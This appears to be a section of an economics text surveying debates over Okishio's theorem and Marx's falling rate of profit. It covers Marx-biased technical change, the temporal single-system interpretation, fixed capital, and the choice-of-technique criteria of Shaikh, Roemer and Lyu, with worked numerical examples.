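### Marx-biased technical change

Michl and Foley follow a long series of innovations in a simpler model, where a single good is used both as equipment and for consumption. They call technical change Marx-biased if it saves labour but needs more capital per unit of output. Each period, a new technique raises output per worker by a proportion g and changes output per unit of capital by a negative proportion x.

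In this model firms pay wages at the end of the period, so the capital they advance consists only of equipment. The gross rate of profit, before any deduction for wear, is the profit share (the part of output that does not go to wages) multiplied by output per unit of capital. Write π for the profit share. If the wage stays the same, the new technique shrinks the wage share from 1 − π to (1 − π)/(1 + g). A firm that wants a higher rate of profit adopts it if

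(1 + x)[1 − (1 − π)/(1 + g)] > π

which simplifies to

π < g(1 + x)/(g − x)

Firms thus adopt the technique only if the profit share is below a threshold. When the profit share is high, wages are a small part of the value of output, so saving labour justifies little extra equipment. With g at 2 per cent and x at −1 per cent, the threshold is 66 per cent. Michl reports that profit shares in most rich countries are well below their measured thresholds.

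Suppose a worker produces 100 units of output with 400 units of equipment and earns 60. Profit is 40, so the profit share is 40 per cent and the rate of profit is 10 per cent. A new technique raises output to 102 and equipment to 412. If the wage stays at 60, profit is 42 and the rate of profit rises to 10.2 per cent, as Okishio's theorem predicts. If the wage instead rises by 2 per cent, in line with productivity, profit is 40.8 and the rate falls to 9.9 per cent.

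With constant shares, the rate of profit falls by 1 per cent of its level every period, because output per unit of capital falls at the same rate. After 69 periods it would have halved, although real wages would have almost quadrupled. The rate of profit can fall even when wages grow more slowly than productivity. In the first period, any wage rise above about 1.3 per cent is enough to lower it.

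The rate of profit is more likely to fall in the one-good model than in the two-industry model, because equipment and consumption are the same good and so equipment can never become cheaper relative to what workers buy. In the two-industry example, equipment did become relatively cheaper, which raised the rate of profit to 32.4 per cent.

How long the fall can continue depends on what causes the bias, and Michl discusses two explanations. Anwar Shaikh holds that employers mechanise to control the labour process, whatever happens to wages, so the bias is a permanent feature of capitalism. Others think that a high wage share leads firms to look for ways of saving labour, even if this requires more equipment. In growth models built on this second idea, output per unit of capital usually stops falling eventually, and so does the rate of profit. If wages persistently lag behind productivity, the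 profit share may instead rise to the adoption threshold, where firms stop adopting the new techniques.

### Why firms do not prevent the fall

Firms that adopt the technique end up with a lower rate of profit than they started with, yet none of them has made a mistake, because wages depend on what all firms do and one firm is too small to affect them. The table shows a single firm's rate of profit in the one-good example, assuming that wages rise with productivity if the other firms adopt it.

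| | The others keep the old technique (wage 60) | The others adopt the new one (wage 61.2) |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the old technique | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| This firm adopts the new technique | 10.2% | 9.9% |

The firm does better by adopting in both columns. But if every firm adopts, they all earn 9.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if none does. Michl therefore calls the falling rate of profit a coordination problem. It has the same form as Marx's story of the first adopter and its imitators, except that here higher wages take away the gain.

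Foreseeing the wage rise doesn't help a firm in this position. If it expects wages to rise by 2 per cent whatever it does, saving labour becomes slightly more attractive, and the adoption threshold goes up from 66 to 66.7 per cent.

Basu (2024), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Profit in Classical-Marxian Models*, gives expectations a larger role. Firms in these models compare the new technique at the wage they expect once it has spread with the old technique at today's wage. Basu finds that if the wage share is constant, some techniques will lower the rate of profit whatever change in wages firms expect. In each such case, though, firms adopt the technique only because they wrongly expect wages to grow more slowly than productivity. Comparing the techniques at different wages suits an employers' association better than a single firm, which cannot hold wages down by refusing to mechanise.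 Basu acknowledges that this comparison treats each firm as a representative of the whole capitalist class.

### Whether wages or machines cause the fall

Freeman and Kliman (2000), in *Two Concepts of Value, Two Rates of Profit, Two Laws of Motion*, object that accepting this view means giving up what Marx was trying to prove. Economists from Smith onwards agreed that the rate of profit falls but disagreed about why. If it falls only when wages go up, Freeman and Kliman write, "the cause of the fall in this case is the rising wage rate", and Marx's theory is just as wrong as if wages had stayed constant.

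The two-industry example gives this objection some support. At either wage, the general rate of profit is higher with the new technique than with the old one:

| | Hourly wage of 0.400 | Hourly wage of 0.457 |
|---|---|---|
| Original technique | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| New technique | 34.2% | 28.5% |

The natural reply is that the wage rise and the change in technique are not independent. With the original technique, a wage of 0.457 would have cut the rate of exploitation from 67 to 46 per cent, so workers would have needed much more bargaining power to win it. With the new technique, they can get it without changing the division between paid and unpaid labour. Michl therefore treats the wage rise as a consequence of innovation. Laibman (1996) likewise argues in *Technical Change, Accumulation and the Rate of Profit Revisited* that viable techniques that lower the rate of profit are possible almost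 everywhere once the effect of technical change on wages is taken into account.

Higher wages alone do not explain the fall either. In the one-good example, suppose output per worker and the wage both rise by 2 per cent but equipment per worker rises only to 408, so that output per unit of capital is unchanged. Profit is again 40.8, and the rate of profit stays at 10 per cent. If the technique needs 412 units of equipment instead, the rate falls to 9.9 per cent. The wage rise is the same in both cases, so the extra equipment accounts for the difference.

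Freeman and Kliman are right that this is a weaker claim than Marx's, since it depends on workers sharing in the gains. But mechanisation still plays a causal role if there is a reason for wages to follow productivity. Assuming a constant wage share means assuming that they do, without explaining why.

Julius (2009), in *The Wage–Wage-...-Wage–Profit Relation in a Multisector Bargaining Economy*, gives a reason for wages to rise with productivity by modelling how workers and employers bargain. Workers receive what they could get outside the firm, such as unemployment benefit, plus a fixed fraction of the value they add above that amount. Holding the fraction and the outside income constant, Julius proves that some techniques that raise profits at current prices still lower the general rate of profit.

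In an example with one good, making a unit takes half a unit of materials and an hour of labour, so an hour of labour adds 0.5 units. Workers could get 0.2 elsewhere and receive half of the remaining 0.3, which makes the wage 0.35 and the rate of profit 30 per cent. Once this wage is agreed, the employer finds a method that needs 0.55 units of materials and three-quarters of an hour. At the agreed wage, the rate of profit rises to 34 per cent. But an hour now adds 0.6, so the next round of bargaining raises the wage to 0.40 even though workers have no more bargaining power than before, and the rate of profit falls to 27 per cent.

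The employer in this example could get back to 30 per cent by returning to the old method and bargaining again. Julius accepts that firms would abandon some profit-lowering techniques for this kind of reason but, in numerical examples with several industries, found others that they would keep. The result also depends on Julius's assumption that workers and employers settle the wage before the innovation arrives and do not anticipate it.

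In Basu's account, whether wages rise with productivity, as this view requires, depends on the kind of economy. Where industry can draw on a large reserve of rural labour, the real wage stays roughly constant and Okishio's result applies. Where workers are well organised, wages keep pace with productivity and the rate of profit can fall. Basu associates this case with the rich countries until the end of the 1970s, after which the wage share declined.

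The third case is a rich economy with weak labour, where wages adjust until the demand for workers grows as fast as the supply. If higher wages draw more people into work, the rate of profit falls only when firms adopt a technique because they expect wages to drop, and wages then drop by less than expected. If the workforce grows at a fixed pace, technique has no effect on the long-run rate of profit, which must settle at the level that makes capital grow at the same pace. All three cases assume that firms still need workers to run the new equipment, so they do not show whether wages would rise if AI replaced those workers altogether.

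## The temporal single-system case against the theorem

Supporters of the temporal single-system interpretation of Marx (TSSI) argue that mechanisation can lower the rate of profit even if the real wage stays constant, whereas the argument from rising wages accepts Okishio's proof but drops that assumption. TSSI supporters object to how Okishio values capital. His price equations use the same price for a good whether a firm is buying or selling it, but firms buy machines and materials before they sell their output, and rising productivity lowers prices in between.

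J. R. Ernst published an early version of this objection in 1982. Andrew Kliman and Ted McGlone arrived at it independently as doctoral students at the University of Utah and published it in 1988. In *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"* (2007), Kliman recalls that McGlone kept asking what was wrong with Marx's account of prices, and that he could not defend the answer their professors had taught them. Alan Freeman became the other main advocate.

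The interpretation is temporal because a good's price may change between the start and end of a period, and single-system because it does not keep separate accounts in labour time and in prices. Freeman (2002), in *Marx After Marx After Sraffa*, imagines an economy that starts with goods worth £200,000, which took 4,000 hours to make, so each pound represents a fiftieth of an hour. One group of firms spends £80,000 on materials and machinery and £20,000 on wages, and its workers put in 2,400 hours. The wages represent 400 hours, which leaves 2,000 hours of surplus value before the firms have sold anything.

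### Two rates of profit from the same harvest

Freeman and Kliman illustrate the argument with an economy that produces only corn. Seed corn is the only capital, wages are zero, and the owners replant the whole harvest. The material rate of profit values inputs and outputs at the same prices, so here it is the extra corn divided by the seed corn. The temporal rate values the seed at what it cost and the harvest at what it later sells for, both measured here in hours of labour.

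| Period | Capital advanced (hours) | New labour (hours) | Value of harvest (hours) | Temporal rate of profit | Seed corn (units) | Harvest (units) | Material rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 600 | 20% | 500 | 600 | 20% |
| 1 | 600 | 100 | 700 | 16.7% | 600 | 750 | 25% |
| 2 | 700 | 100 | 800 | 14.3% | 750 | 975 | 30% |

The owners reinvest all their profit, so capital grows by 100 hours each period. Workers still add only 100 hours each period, so the temporal profit rate falls. Harvests also improve, which spreads the labour over more corn and lowers the value of a unit of corn from 1 hour at the start to 0.93 hours at the end of period 1 and 0.82 at the end of period 2.

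A farmer cannot avoid the fall in the profit rate by keeping the original method. With it, 600 units of seed would yield 720 units in period 1, which would sell for 672 hours' worth of value at the new price. That is a return of 12 per cent, while everyone else earns 16.7 per cent.

Freeman and Kliman claim that the rate of profit can fall in this way, and they deny ever claiming that it must. The labour figures in the table are also compatible with a constant material rate of 20 per cent, or with failed harvests that make the material rate fall faster than the temporal one. But one case is enough to contradict the claim that cheaper techniques can never lower the rate of profit.

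Two assumptions produce this result. One is temporal valuation, and the other is Marx's premise that living labour is the only source of new value. Dropping either of them brings back the material rate, as three ways of valuing period 1 show:

| Rule for valuing corn | Capital | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed at its purchase price; only labour adds value | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Seed and harvest at the same price; only labour adds value | 400 | 100 | 25% |
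| Seed at its purchase price; each extra unit of corn adds 1 | 600 | 150 | 25% |

Under the second rule, 100 hours of labour produce 150 extra units of corn, so a unit is worth two-thirds of an hour and 600 units of seed are worth 400 hours. Yet the farmers had just bought that seed for the equivalent of 600 hours. Kliman objects that a price cut during the year can only make next year's seed cheaper, not reduce what firms have already spent.

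The third rule is consistent with what the farmers paid, but under it an hour's work adds more value as harvests improve, which contradicts Marx. Someone who does not accept the labour theory of value may find nothing wrong with this rule, so the corn table alone won't persuade them that profitability has fallen.

### Why capital grows even when goods get cheaper

The TSSI also supplies a step missing from Marx's ceiling argument by giving a reason why the value of capital would keep growing even as machines and materials get cheaper. Marx was certain that it does. Freeman (2000), in *Making Sense of the Falling Rate of Profit*, quotes him as writing that the cheapening of raw materials "checks but does not cancel the growth in the value" of this capital.

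In Freeman and Kliman's accounting, next period's capital equals this period's capital plus the profit that owners reinvest, so it grows whenever they reinvest any. If existing equipment loses value, owners must deduct the loss from profit. Cheaper equipment therefore can't reduce the value of capital already invested without first lowering the rate of profit.

Freeman and Kliman also calculate the long-run profit rate when profit is a constant share of new value. The temporal rate approaches the growth rate of total working hours divided by the share of profit that owners reinvest. If hours grow by 2 per cent a year and owners reinvest half their profit, the rate approaches 4 per cent. If hours stop growing, it approaches zero, however productive workers become. An economy without workers would produce no new value on this measure. The material rate approaches the growth rate of net output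 divided by the share of profit reinvested. Productivity growth makes output grow faster than hours, so the two rates usually diverge.

In an earlier paper, *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* (1998), Freeman went further and concluded that with a constant real wage, the profit rate must fall as long as capital accumulates in value terms. The later formula does not support this. If hours grow by 2 per cent and half of profit is reinvested, a rate that starts at 3 per cent rises towards 4 per cent while capital is still growing.

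### The exchange with Laibman and Foley

David Laibman and Duncan Foley debated these results with Freeman and Kliman in the journal *Research in Political Economy* in 1999 and 2000. Laibman first argued that the temporal rate falls towards zero only in artificial cases, and that replacing old equipment would pull it towards the material rate. But in the corn economy, farmers use up and replace all their capital every period, and the two rates still diverge.

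Laibman also made the temporal profit rate equal the material one by valuing new investment goods at the labour they require under the latest methods. Kliman objected that firms in this example sold those goods at their average value but bought them at a lower one, so part of their profit came from the difference. According to Kliman and Freeman's *Rejoinder to Duncan Foley and David Laibman* (2000), Laibman later conceded that the example used two different values.

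In 2000 Laibman proposed what he called a tracking theorem. If the material rate rises towards a limit, the temporal rate either falls towards a limit or falls and then rises towards a limit below the material rate. Laibman held that the temporal rate falls to zero only under extreme conditions, including a constant workforce and the reinvestment of all output. Kliman and Freeman replied that one rate doesn't track the other if it can fall for ever while the other rises for ever. They also constructed a case without those conditions in which the temporal rate falls to zero while the material rate rises without limit.

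Foley similarly found that continuing technical change can keep the money rate of profit below the material rate, but in his example the gap does not grow without limit. Freeman and Kliman accepted this but did not see why it mattered. In the corn economy, the gap cannot exceed 50 percentage points, because the material rate approaches 50 per cent and the temporal rate approaches zero.

Foley and Laibman's results narrow the claim, though. The gap between the temporal and material rates depends on how fast prices fall, so if productivity grows steadily, the gap eventually stops widening and the temporal rate may start to rise again. Kliman notes that the temporal rate falls relative to the material rate when productivity growth speeds up. A long decline in the temporal rate therefore requires productivity growth to keep accelerating, or a slow adjustment like the one in the corn economy.

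Tazoe (2011), in *The Vindication of the Okishio Theorem*, revised one of Laibman's later models and concluded that once firms scrap old capital, the temporal rate must rise whenever the theorem's conditions hold. This can't be true of every temporal model. In the corn economy, no old capital survives from one period to the next, yet the temporal rate still falls. The result must depend on other features of Tazoe's model.

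Roberto Veneziani raised a different objection, which Kliman answers in the 2007 book. Kliman's model assumes that capitalists invest by a fixed rule whatever happens to profits. If they invested less as the profit rate fell, productivity growth would slow and the rate might recover. Kliman accepts that this is quite possible but thinks it is consistent with Marx's view, since Marx expected falling profits to cause recurrent crises that would restore profitability and did not predict a permanent decline.

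### Inflation and the money rate of profit

Prices in most countries have risen for decades, which might seem to make an argument about falling prices irrelevant. Foley's formula for an economy with one good shows why it isn't. If firms buy inputs at price p₀ and sell output at price p₁, then

money rate = (p₁/p₀) × material rate + (p₁ − p₀)/p₀

or, more simply,

1 + money rate = (1 + material rate) × (1 + inflation)

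Freeman and Kliman use the formula for an example in which the material rate rises and inflation slows. The last row removes inflation again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Material rate of profit | 10% | 12% |
| Inflation | 8% | 2% |
| Money rate of profit | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Money rate, adjusted for inflation | 10% | 12% |

Prices rise throughout, but the money rate of profit falls because prices rise more slowly than before. The formula contains no labour-time quantities, so the example does not depend on Marx's theory of value.

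The weakness of the example, shown in the last row, is that adjusting for inflation gives exactly the material rates. Dividing 1.188 by 1.08 gives 1.10, and dividing 1.1424 by 1.02 gives 1.12. Likewise, in the corn economy, adjusting the temporal rates for the price of corn gives 20, 25 and 30 per cent. Measured in goods, profitability has risen, as Okishio concluded.

Kliman and Freeman reply that Marx's real rate of profit removes inflation differently, by adjusting for the monetary expression of labour time (MELT), the amount of money that represents an hour of labour. If the MELT is constant, a good that takes less labour to make sells for less money. They regard this price fall as a real change and do not remove it.

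Foley objected that the money rate falls in Kliman's examples only because the MELT changes. Freeman and Kliman answered with an example in which the MELT, as Foley defines it, stays constant. When productivity starts to grow by 5 per cent a period in this example, the material rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent and the money rate falls from 4 per cent to zero.

In another of Kliman's examples, the MELT grows by 20 per cent a year. The price of corn never falls, but its inflation rate drops from 20 to 4 per cent as harvests improve, and the money rate of profit drops from 50 to 40 per cent.

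These examples depend on money as well as technology. If a central bank kept the price of corn constant in the first table, farmers' money rates of profit would equal the material rates of 20, 25 and 30 per cent. Foley made the related point that it would be unsatisfactory to dismiss a falling rate of profit just because inflation can raise the money rate to any level. Kliman and Freeman agree, and argue that when easy credit keeps prices up, the problem reappears as debt crises. They may be right, but their numerical examples do not include credit.

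### Whether Okishio proved that the rate of profit cannot fall

In *The Okishio Theorem*, Kliman points out that Okishio's premise of equal returns in every industry does not determine the level of the profit rate. In an example from the economist Piero Sraffa, two industries make wheat and iron, and each earns 25 per cent if prices stay constant. If both prices fall by 4 per cent between purchase and sale, the two returns are still equal, but each is 20 per cent.

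Kliman then builds a two-industry example that satisfies the theorem's stated premises, including a fixed real wage above zero. Output and iron inputs grow by 10 per cent each period while labour grows by only 1.2 per cent, so every new technique cuts costs. Okishio's rate of profit rises from 22 to 25 per cent, but the rate firms actually earn falls from 22 to 15 per cent because prices eventually fall by about 8 per cent each period.

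Kliman acknowledges that if firms innovate only once, prices settle and the temporal profit rate converges to Okishio's rate. His argument therefore applies only if the next innovation arrives before prices have adjusted to the previous one.

Foley accepted the logical point, writing that "Okishio's theorem as literally stated is wrong" (quoted by Kliman and Freeman), because the money and labour-time rates can fall in the circumstances it covers. But he believed that Okishio had only meant to prove something about the material rate, and Laibman insisted that nobody had ever claimed more. Tazoe likewise argues that Okishio's paper does not concern the labour-time rate, and that TSSI authors are attacking an economic ideology to which they have attached Okishio's name.

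Kliman and Freeman find this hard to believe, since Okishio himself presented his result as evidence against Marx's law, which concerns value and not quantities of goods. In 2022, the Spanish economist Juan Ramón Rallo objected that the TSSI calculates a different rate of profit from the one in the theorem. Kliman answers in *Rallo’s Anti-Marx Critique of Marx and the TSSI* that the theorem is false if it is about capitalism and cannot refute Marx if it is pure mathematics.

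This choice is a little too stark, because a result about constant prices can still be informative about an economy where prices change slowly. But Kliman is right about the logic. Okishio's proof is sound for comparing one set of constant prices with another, but it does not show that cost-cutting techniques can never lower the profit rate firms earn while prices are still falling.

### Which rate of profit Marx meant

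Whether Okishio refuted Marx also depends on which rate of profit Marx meant. Kliman's evidence includes Marx's definition of surplus value as the money a capitalist finally withdraws from circulation minus the sum originally put in. In a manuscript of 1861–63, Marx also described profit as the increase in capital's value since it entered production. Both passages compare the end of a period with its start. Kliman adds that Marx's law follows from Marx's own premises on a temporal reading but contradicts them on the usual one, and he thinks readers should prefer the interpretation that makes the text consistent.

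Gary Mongiovi, a follower of Sraffa, criticised the TSSI in 2002. In a passage that Freeman quotes, he argued that prices depend on the rate of profit, so economists must work out the two together. Freeman replied that this period's profit depends only on the prices firms have already paid and the labour they employ, as in the £200,000 example. Both agree that if inputs and outputs must have the same prices, physical output rather than labour time determines the amount of value.

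Veneziani (2004), in *The Temporal Single-System Interpretation of Marx's Economics*, objected that the TSSI has no clear concept of equilibrium and obtains Marx's results by assuming that values equal market prices, apart from short-run deviations. Mohun and Veneziani (2009), in *The Temporal Single-System Interpretation*, focused on the MELT, which is the total price of output divided by the labour time that the output represents. That labour time includes the labour time of the inputs, and converting the inputs' price into hours requires the previous period's MELT, which depends on the one before. Mohun and Veneziani conclude that this chain has no defined starting point.

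Freeman and Kliman reply that one should expect the MELT to depend on the past, because earlier events always determine it. The objection is fair, but in practice any error in the starting figure shrinks with time. If inputs cost £600 and the output sells for £700, only about 86 per cent of the error carries over to the next period. The objection does not apply to Foley's formula for the money rate of profit, which does not use the MELT.

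Mohun and Veneziani also deny that criticising the TSSI amounts to criticising Marx. They point to the New Interpretation, which Foley and Gérard Duménil proposed. It is also consistent but keeps a different set of Marx's conclusions. The TSSI therefore offers one way to read Marx's law without contradiction, but others remain possible.

### Historical cost, replacement cost and debt

Accountants can value a machine at historical cost (what the firm paid for it) or at replacement cost (what an equivalent machine costs now). Suppose a firm bought a machine for $2,000 and makes $100 a year with it, a return of 5 per cent. If the same machine now costs $1,000, the return at replacement cost is 10 per cent. Laibman argued that the replacement-cost rate guides investment because it is the return a firm could get by buying today. An investor who could earn 6 per cent elsewhere would choose the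 machine at today's price.

Laibman is right that what the firm once paid doesn't matter to someone buying now. But the return is 10 per cent only if the machine goes on bringing in $100 a year. Kliman and Freeman point out that businesses use measures such as net present value and the internal rate of return, which compare today's outlay with future receipts at expected prices. If firms expect their product to get cheaper, the replacement-cost rate overstates what they can earn. The temporal rate is the better guide for a new investment when firms correctly foresee the fall in prices.

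Kliman and Freeman give the example of a firm that borrows $1,000, buys a computer and uses it to make two more, which sell for $500 each a year later. The material rate of profit is 100 per cent, but the firm has made no profit in money and still owes interest. Someone who had kept $1,000 in cash would have done just as well, since the same money now buys two computers.

If the firm had owned its first computer outright, it could have doubled its stock. But it owes a fixed sum of money and must sell both computers to repay it. The material rate therefore measures how much the economy's stock of goods can grow, while the money rate determines whether a borrower can repay its debts.

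The same applies when inflation merely slows. In Freeman and Kliman's inflation example, a firm that borrowed at a fixed 12 per cent would at first earn a profit rate 6.8 percentage points above its interest rate, but only 2.2 points above it after inflation fell. New borrowers might avoid this if interest rates fell with inflation, but firms with existing fixed-rate debts would not.

When prices fall, creditors gain much of what debtors lose, so falling prices can ruin firms without making the economy as a whole less productive. Kliman and Freeman cite Mervyn King of the Bank of England, who called debt deflation "a real not monetary phenomenon" because this shift of wealth reduces demand and output. Here the TSSI identifies a cause of crises missing from Okishio's equations, which contain neither debts nor falling prices.

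### Losses on machines that become obsolete

Durable equipment can lose value while a firm is still using it. Freeman describes a capitalist who buys a computer for £3,000 and later finds that it is worth only £1,000. The capitalist has lost £2,000, and valuing the computer at its new price does not undo the loss.

Suppose the computer brings in £600 in its first year, before allowing for its loss of value. Measured against its replacement cost of £1,000, the rate of profit is 60 per cent. But the computer has also lost £2,000 in value, so the owner is £1,400 worse off, a return of minus 47 per cent on the £3,000 originally paid. The owner can't recover the loss by charging more, because rivals can buy the same computer for £1,000. Owners of any equipment that quickly gets cheaper, including AI hardware, face the same risk.

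Kliman accepts that the lower value raises the rate of return in later years. Once the owner has written off £2,000, another £600 would be a 60 per cent return on the remaining £1,000. But newcomers could earn the same return, so competition would probably lower the price of what the computers produce. If machines keep becoming obsolete early, the high returns after each write-off may never make up for the losses.

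Alberro and Persky showed in 1981 that the material rate of profit can also fall if better machines unexpectedly lead firms to scrap new ones before they wear out. Kliman does not count this as support for Marx, because the scrapped machines produce less over their lives than their owners expected, whereas Marx's law attributes the fall to rising productivity. The result also depends on firms not foreseeing the scrapping. A firm that foresees a £2,000 loss will buy the computer only if it expects to earn enough to cover the loss, so it may wait for the price to fall or keep its old equipment for longer.

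## Durable machines and the rule by which firms choose techniques

Anwar Shaikh, an economist at the New School for Social Research in New York, disputed how Okishio's firms choose a technique. Shaikh (1978), in *Notes on Dobbs Theory of Crisis*, argued that firms compete for sales by cutting their unit costs and then their prices. A firm may therefore have to adopt a technique that earns less on its capital, because a rival that adopted it first could undersell everyone else.

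The argument depends on fixed capital, meaning equipment that lasts for several production periods. In Okishio's proof all capital is circulating capital, so the capital a firm advances in a period equals its costs. A technique that lowers those costs at given prices must therefore raise the firm's rate of profit. When machines are durable, a firm can lower its yearly costs by tying up far more capital, so lower costs no longer guarantee a higher rate of profit.

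### Higher margins and lower returns

In Michl's account of Shaikh's criterion, firms choose the technique with the higher profit margin, which is profit divided by the cost of wages, materials and wear on equipment. The rate of profit is the same profit divided by all the capital advanced.

Suppose a factory sells an article for £100. Each article costs £80 to make and requires £100 of capital, so the factory earns 20 per cent, the same as firms in other trades. A new technique lowers the cost to £70 but requires £200 of capital. At the current price, it would raise the profit margin on cost from 25 to 43 per cent but lower the rate of profit from 20 to 15 per cent. The table shows how the rate of profit changes if the price falls.

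| Price of the article | Rate of profit with the old technique | Rate of profit with the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 20% | 15% |
| £90 | 10% | 10% |
| £85 | 5% | 7.5% |
| £75 | −5% | 2.5% |

A firm that wants the highest rate of profit at the current price keeps the old technique. In Shaikh's account, a firm adopts the new one because it can then sell at £75 and still make a small profit, while its rivals lose £5 on every article. Marx remarked that no capitalist voluntarily adopts a method that reduces the rate of profit. Shaikh stresses the word "voluntarily" and argues that competition leaves firms no choice.

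The two techniques earn the same rate of profit at £90. Below that price, the new technique has both the higher rate of profit and the higher margin, so a firm that expects a price war to push the price below £90 should adopt it under either criterion. Shaikh's criterion and the ordinary one lead to different choices only while the price stays above £90.

But the firm that starts the price war lowers its own return from 20 per cent to 15 by adopting the new technique, and to less than 10 if it cuts the price far enough to hurt its rivals. It might accept this for a while to take their customers. Once it raised the price back to £100, though, newcomers could enter with the old technique and earn 20 per cent, so the firm gains from the price war only if something keeps them out.

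Durable equipment also helps the defenders. If £10 of the old technique's £80 cost is wear on machines that rivals have already bought, they can keep selling at £70 until those machines wear out, and at that price the innovator makes no profit.

### Replies to Shaikh

Roemer objected that Shaikh had applied a test designed for circulating capital to fixed capital, where it does not fit. A firm that compares only its running costs will sometimes choose techniques that lower the rate of profit, but when a technique needs fixed capital, Roemer wrote, "any rational capitalist must take it into account". The price of a good has to cover a return on the equipment used to make it as well as the running costs, so a firm that ignored this return when choosing a machine would be ignoring part of the price it needs to charge.

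Takeshi Nakatani and Ian Steedman also criticised Shaikh's criterion in 1980. Shaikh replied in *Marxian vs Perf. Competition Choice of Tech* (1980) by contrasting Marx's idea of competition with textbook perfect competition. According to Michl, Shaikh objects that Okishio's followers treat the general rate of profit as an opportunity cost, the return a firm gives up by not investing elsewhere, an idea Shaikh traces to neoclassical economics.

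Yet the idea is also in Smith, Ricardo and Marx. They all thought competition equalises rates of profit because owners move their capital to wherever it earns most. It would be odd if those owners didn't also compare returns when choosing between machines.

Michl shows that the dispute matters only over a certain range of wages. When wages are high enough, a labour-saving technique raises both the profit margin and the rate of profit, so the two criteria agree. This makes the criteria hard to tell apart in econometric tests, since a technique that meets the stricter criterion also meets Shaikh's.

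### Roemer's theorem for durable machines

Roemer also extended Okishio's theorem to fixed capital. He began with machines that last for ever, the opposite extreme from Okishio's circulating capital. Let F be the table of machines that each industry needs per unit of output, with A, l, p and w standing for material inputs, labour, prices and the hourly wage as before. Prices then satisfy

p = rpF + (1 + r)(pA + wl)

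The term rpF is the return on machines. The machines never wear out, so they add nothing else to the price.

A firm that already owns old machines needs a larger gain to justify buying new ones than a newcomer does. The old machines have no other use, so scrapping them recovers nothing, and the firm needs to earn the general rate of profit on the whole cost of the new ones. A newcomer has to buy one kind or the other, so it needs to earn that rate only on the difference in cost.

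Suppose the £100 and £200 of capital in the factory example consist entirely of machines that last for ever, and other trades earn 20 per cent.

| Saving in running costs per article | Would a newcomer choose the new machines? | Would an established firm scrap its old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | No, because £100 of extra capital has to earn £20 | No, because £200 of new capital has to earn £40 |
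| £30 | Yes | No |
| £50 | Yes | Yes |

With a saving of £30, newcomers enter and the price falls. If the rate in other trades stays at 20 per cent, the price falls to £90, at which a newcomer with running costs of £50 earns £40 on £200. An established firm still makes £10 an article with its old machines, so it keeps them, even though £10 is a poor return on the £100 they cost. Roemer compares the newcomers' advantage to a rent. The advantage is permanent if machines last for ever, but real machines wear out, and established firms will then replace them with the new kind.

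Roemer proves that the general rate of profit rises in both cases if the real wage is fixed and the industry is basic. The argument is the same as in Okishio's theorem, except that firms adopt new machines only if they can earn more than the old rate of profit on all the capital involved.

For machines that do wear out, Roemer used a model devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a used machine counts as one of the products of the process that used it. A weaver, for example, starts the year with a new loom and ends it with cloth and a one-year-old loom. The equations that determine every other price also determine the price of the old loom, and therefore how much it has depreciated.

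This kind of model may have several equilibria with different rates of profit, and an economy could move to one with a lower rate for reasons unrelated to technology. Roemer avoids this problem by using the lowest rate of profit for which some set of prices lets no process earn more. He proves that a new process that earns more than this rate at current prices cannot lower it. The new process raises the rate if only one set of prices is compatible with the old rate, and may otherwise leave it unchanged, as an improvement in a luxury industry does.

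Treating old machines as products brings the theorem close to joint production, for which Salvadori gave a counterexample in 1981. In his example, a cost-cutting technique lowers the rate of profit. Takao Fujimoto replied in 1983 that the fall comes from how joint products affect each other's prices, not from fixed capital. For instance, if a cheaper source of mutton lowers the price of mutton, shepherds may have to charge more for wool. In a later survey, Fujimoto adds that he and Ravindra Ranade found a fairly weak condition under which the theorem holds even with joint production, and that Salvadori's example does not meet it.

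Roemer accepted Alberro and Persky's argument that unexpected scrapping can lower the rate of profit, but he doubted that firms would keep being surprised. After a few early write-offs, they would insist that a machine pay for itself within, say, five years, and big research laboratories make the pace of innovation easier to forecast.

### What counts as a cost

Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, reopened the question by asking what firms count as a cost. Operating cost is materials, wages and depreciation. Capitalised cost adds the profit that the firm's capital would earn at the general rate of profit. If that rate is 20 per cent, a £1,000 machine that loses 8 per cent of its value a year adds £80 to yearly operating cost and £280 to yearly capitalised cost.

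In Roemer's general model, the value of a used machine depends on the rate of profit, so depreciation cannot be calculated independently of that rate. Lyu concludes that Roemer's firms must compare capitalised costs, and argues that Okishio meant operating cost. Okishio's price equation puts profit outside the brackets that contain cost. Marx also separated profit from cost in *Capital Volume Three*, where the cost price of a commodity includes the wear of equipment but excludes surplus value. Lyu adds that modern accounting standards treat depreciation as a production cost but usually treat interest as a separate finance charge.

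Suppose that firms do choose by operating cost. Let K be the value of the equipment behind each unit of output, δ the share of it that wears out each period, r the initial general rate of profit and S the saving in wages. A new technique multiplies the equipment by κ. It lowers operating cost if the saving in wages exceeds the extra wear:

κ < 1 + S / (δK)

The general rate of profit rises only if the saving also covers the normal return on the extra equipment:

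κ < 1 + (1 + r)S / [(r + δ)K]

The saving is multiplied by 1 + r here because firms pay wages in advance, so a lower wage bill also frees some capital. If equipment lasts only one period, δ is 1 and the two limits are identical, which gives Okishio's theorem. If it lasts longer, the second limit is lower than the first. Lyu concludes that firms will adopt techniques between the two limits, and that these techniques lower the general rate of profit while real wages stay the same.

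Lyu illustrates this with two consumer goods and one capital good, whose price is set at 1. Initially, a unit of the first consumer good takes 0.4 hours of labour and 0.3 units of equipment, 8 per cent of which wears out each period, and the general rate of profit is 38.7 per cent. A new technique cuts the labour by 35 per cent, which saves 0.351 in wages. The general rate falls if the technique needs more than 4.47 times the original equipment, but the technique still reduces operating cost if it needs less than 15.61 times the original equipment.

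The table shows four versions of the technique, calculated from Lyu's equations. For each version, it also gives the rate of profit a single firm would earn by adopting it at the original prices, and what the good would cost once every firm in the industry had adopted it.

| Equipment, as a multiple of the old | Saving in operating cost | Single adopter's rate of profit at the original prices | General rate of profit after all adopt | Price of the good in hours of pay after all adopt |
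|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.327 | 60.2% | 48.9% | 0.75 |
| 4.47 | 0.267 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.039 | 13.1% | 21.4% | 0.91 |

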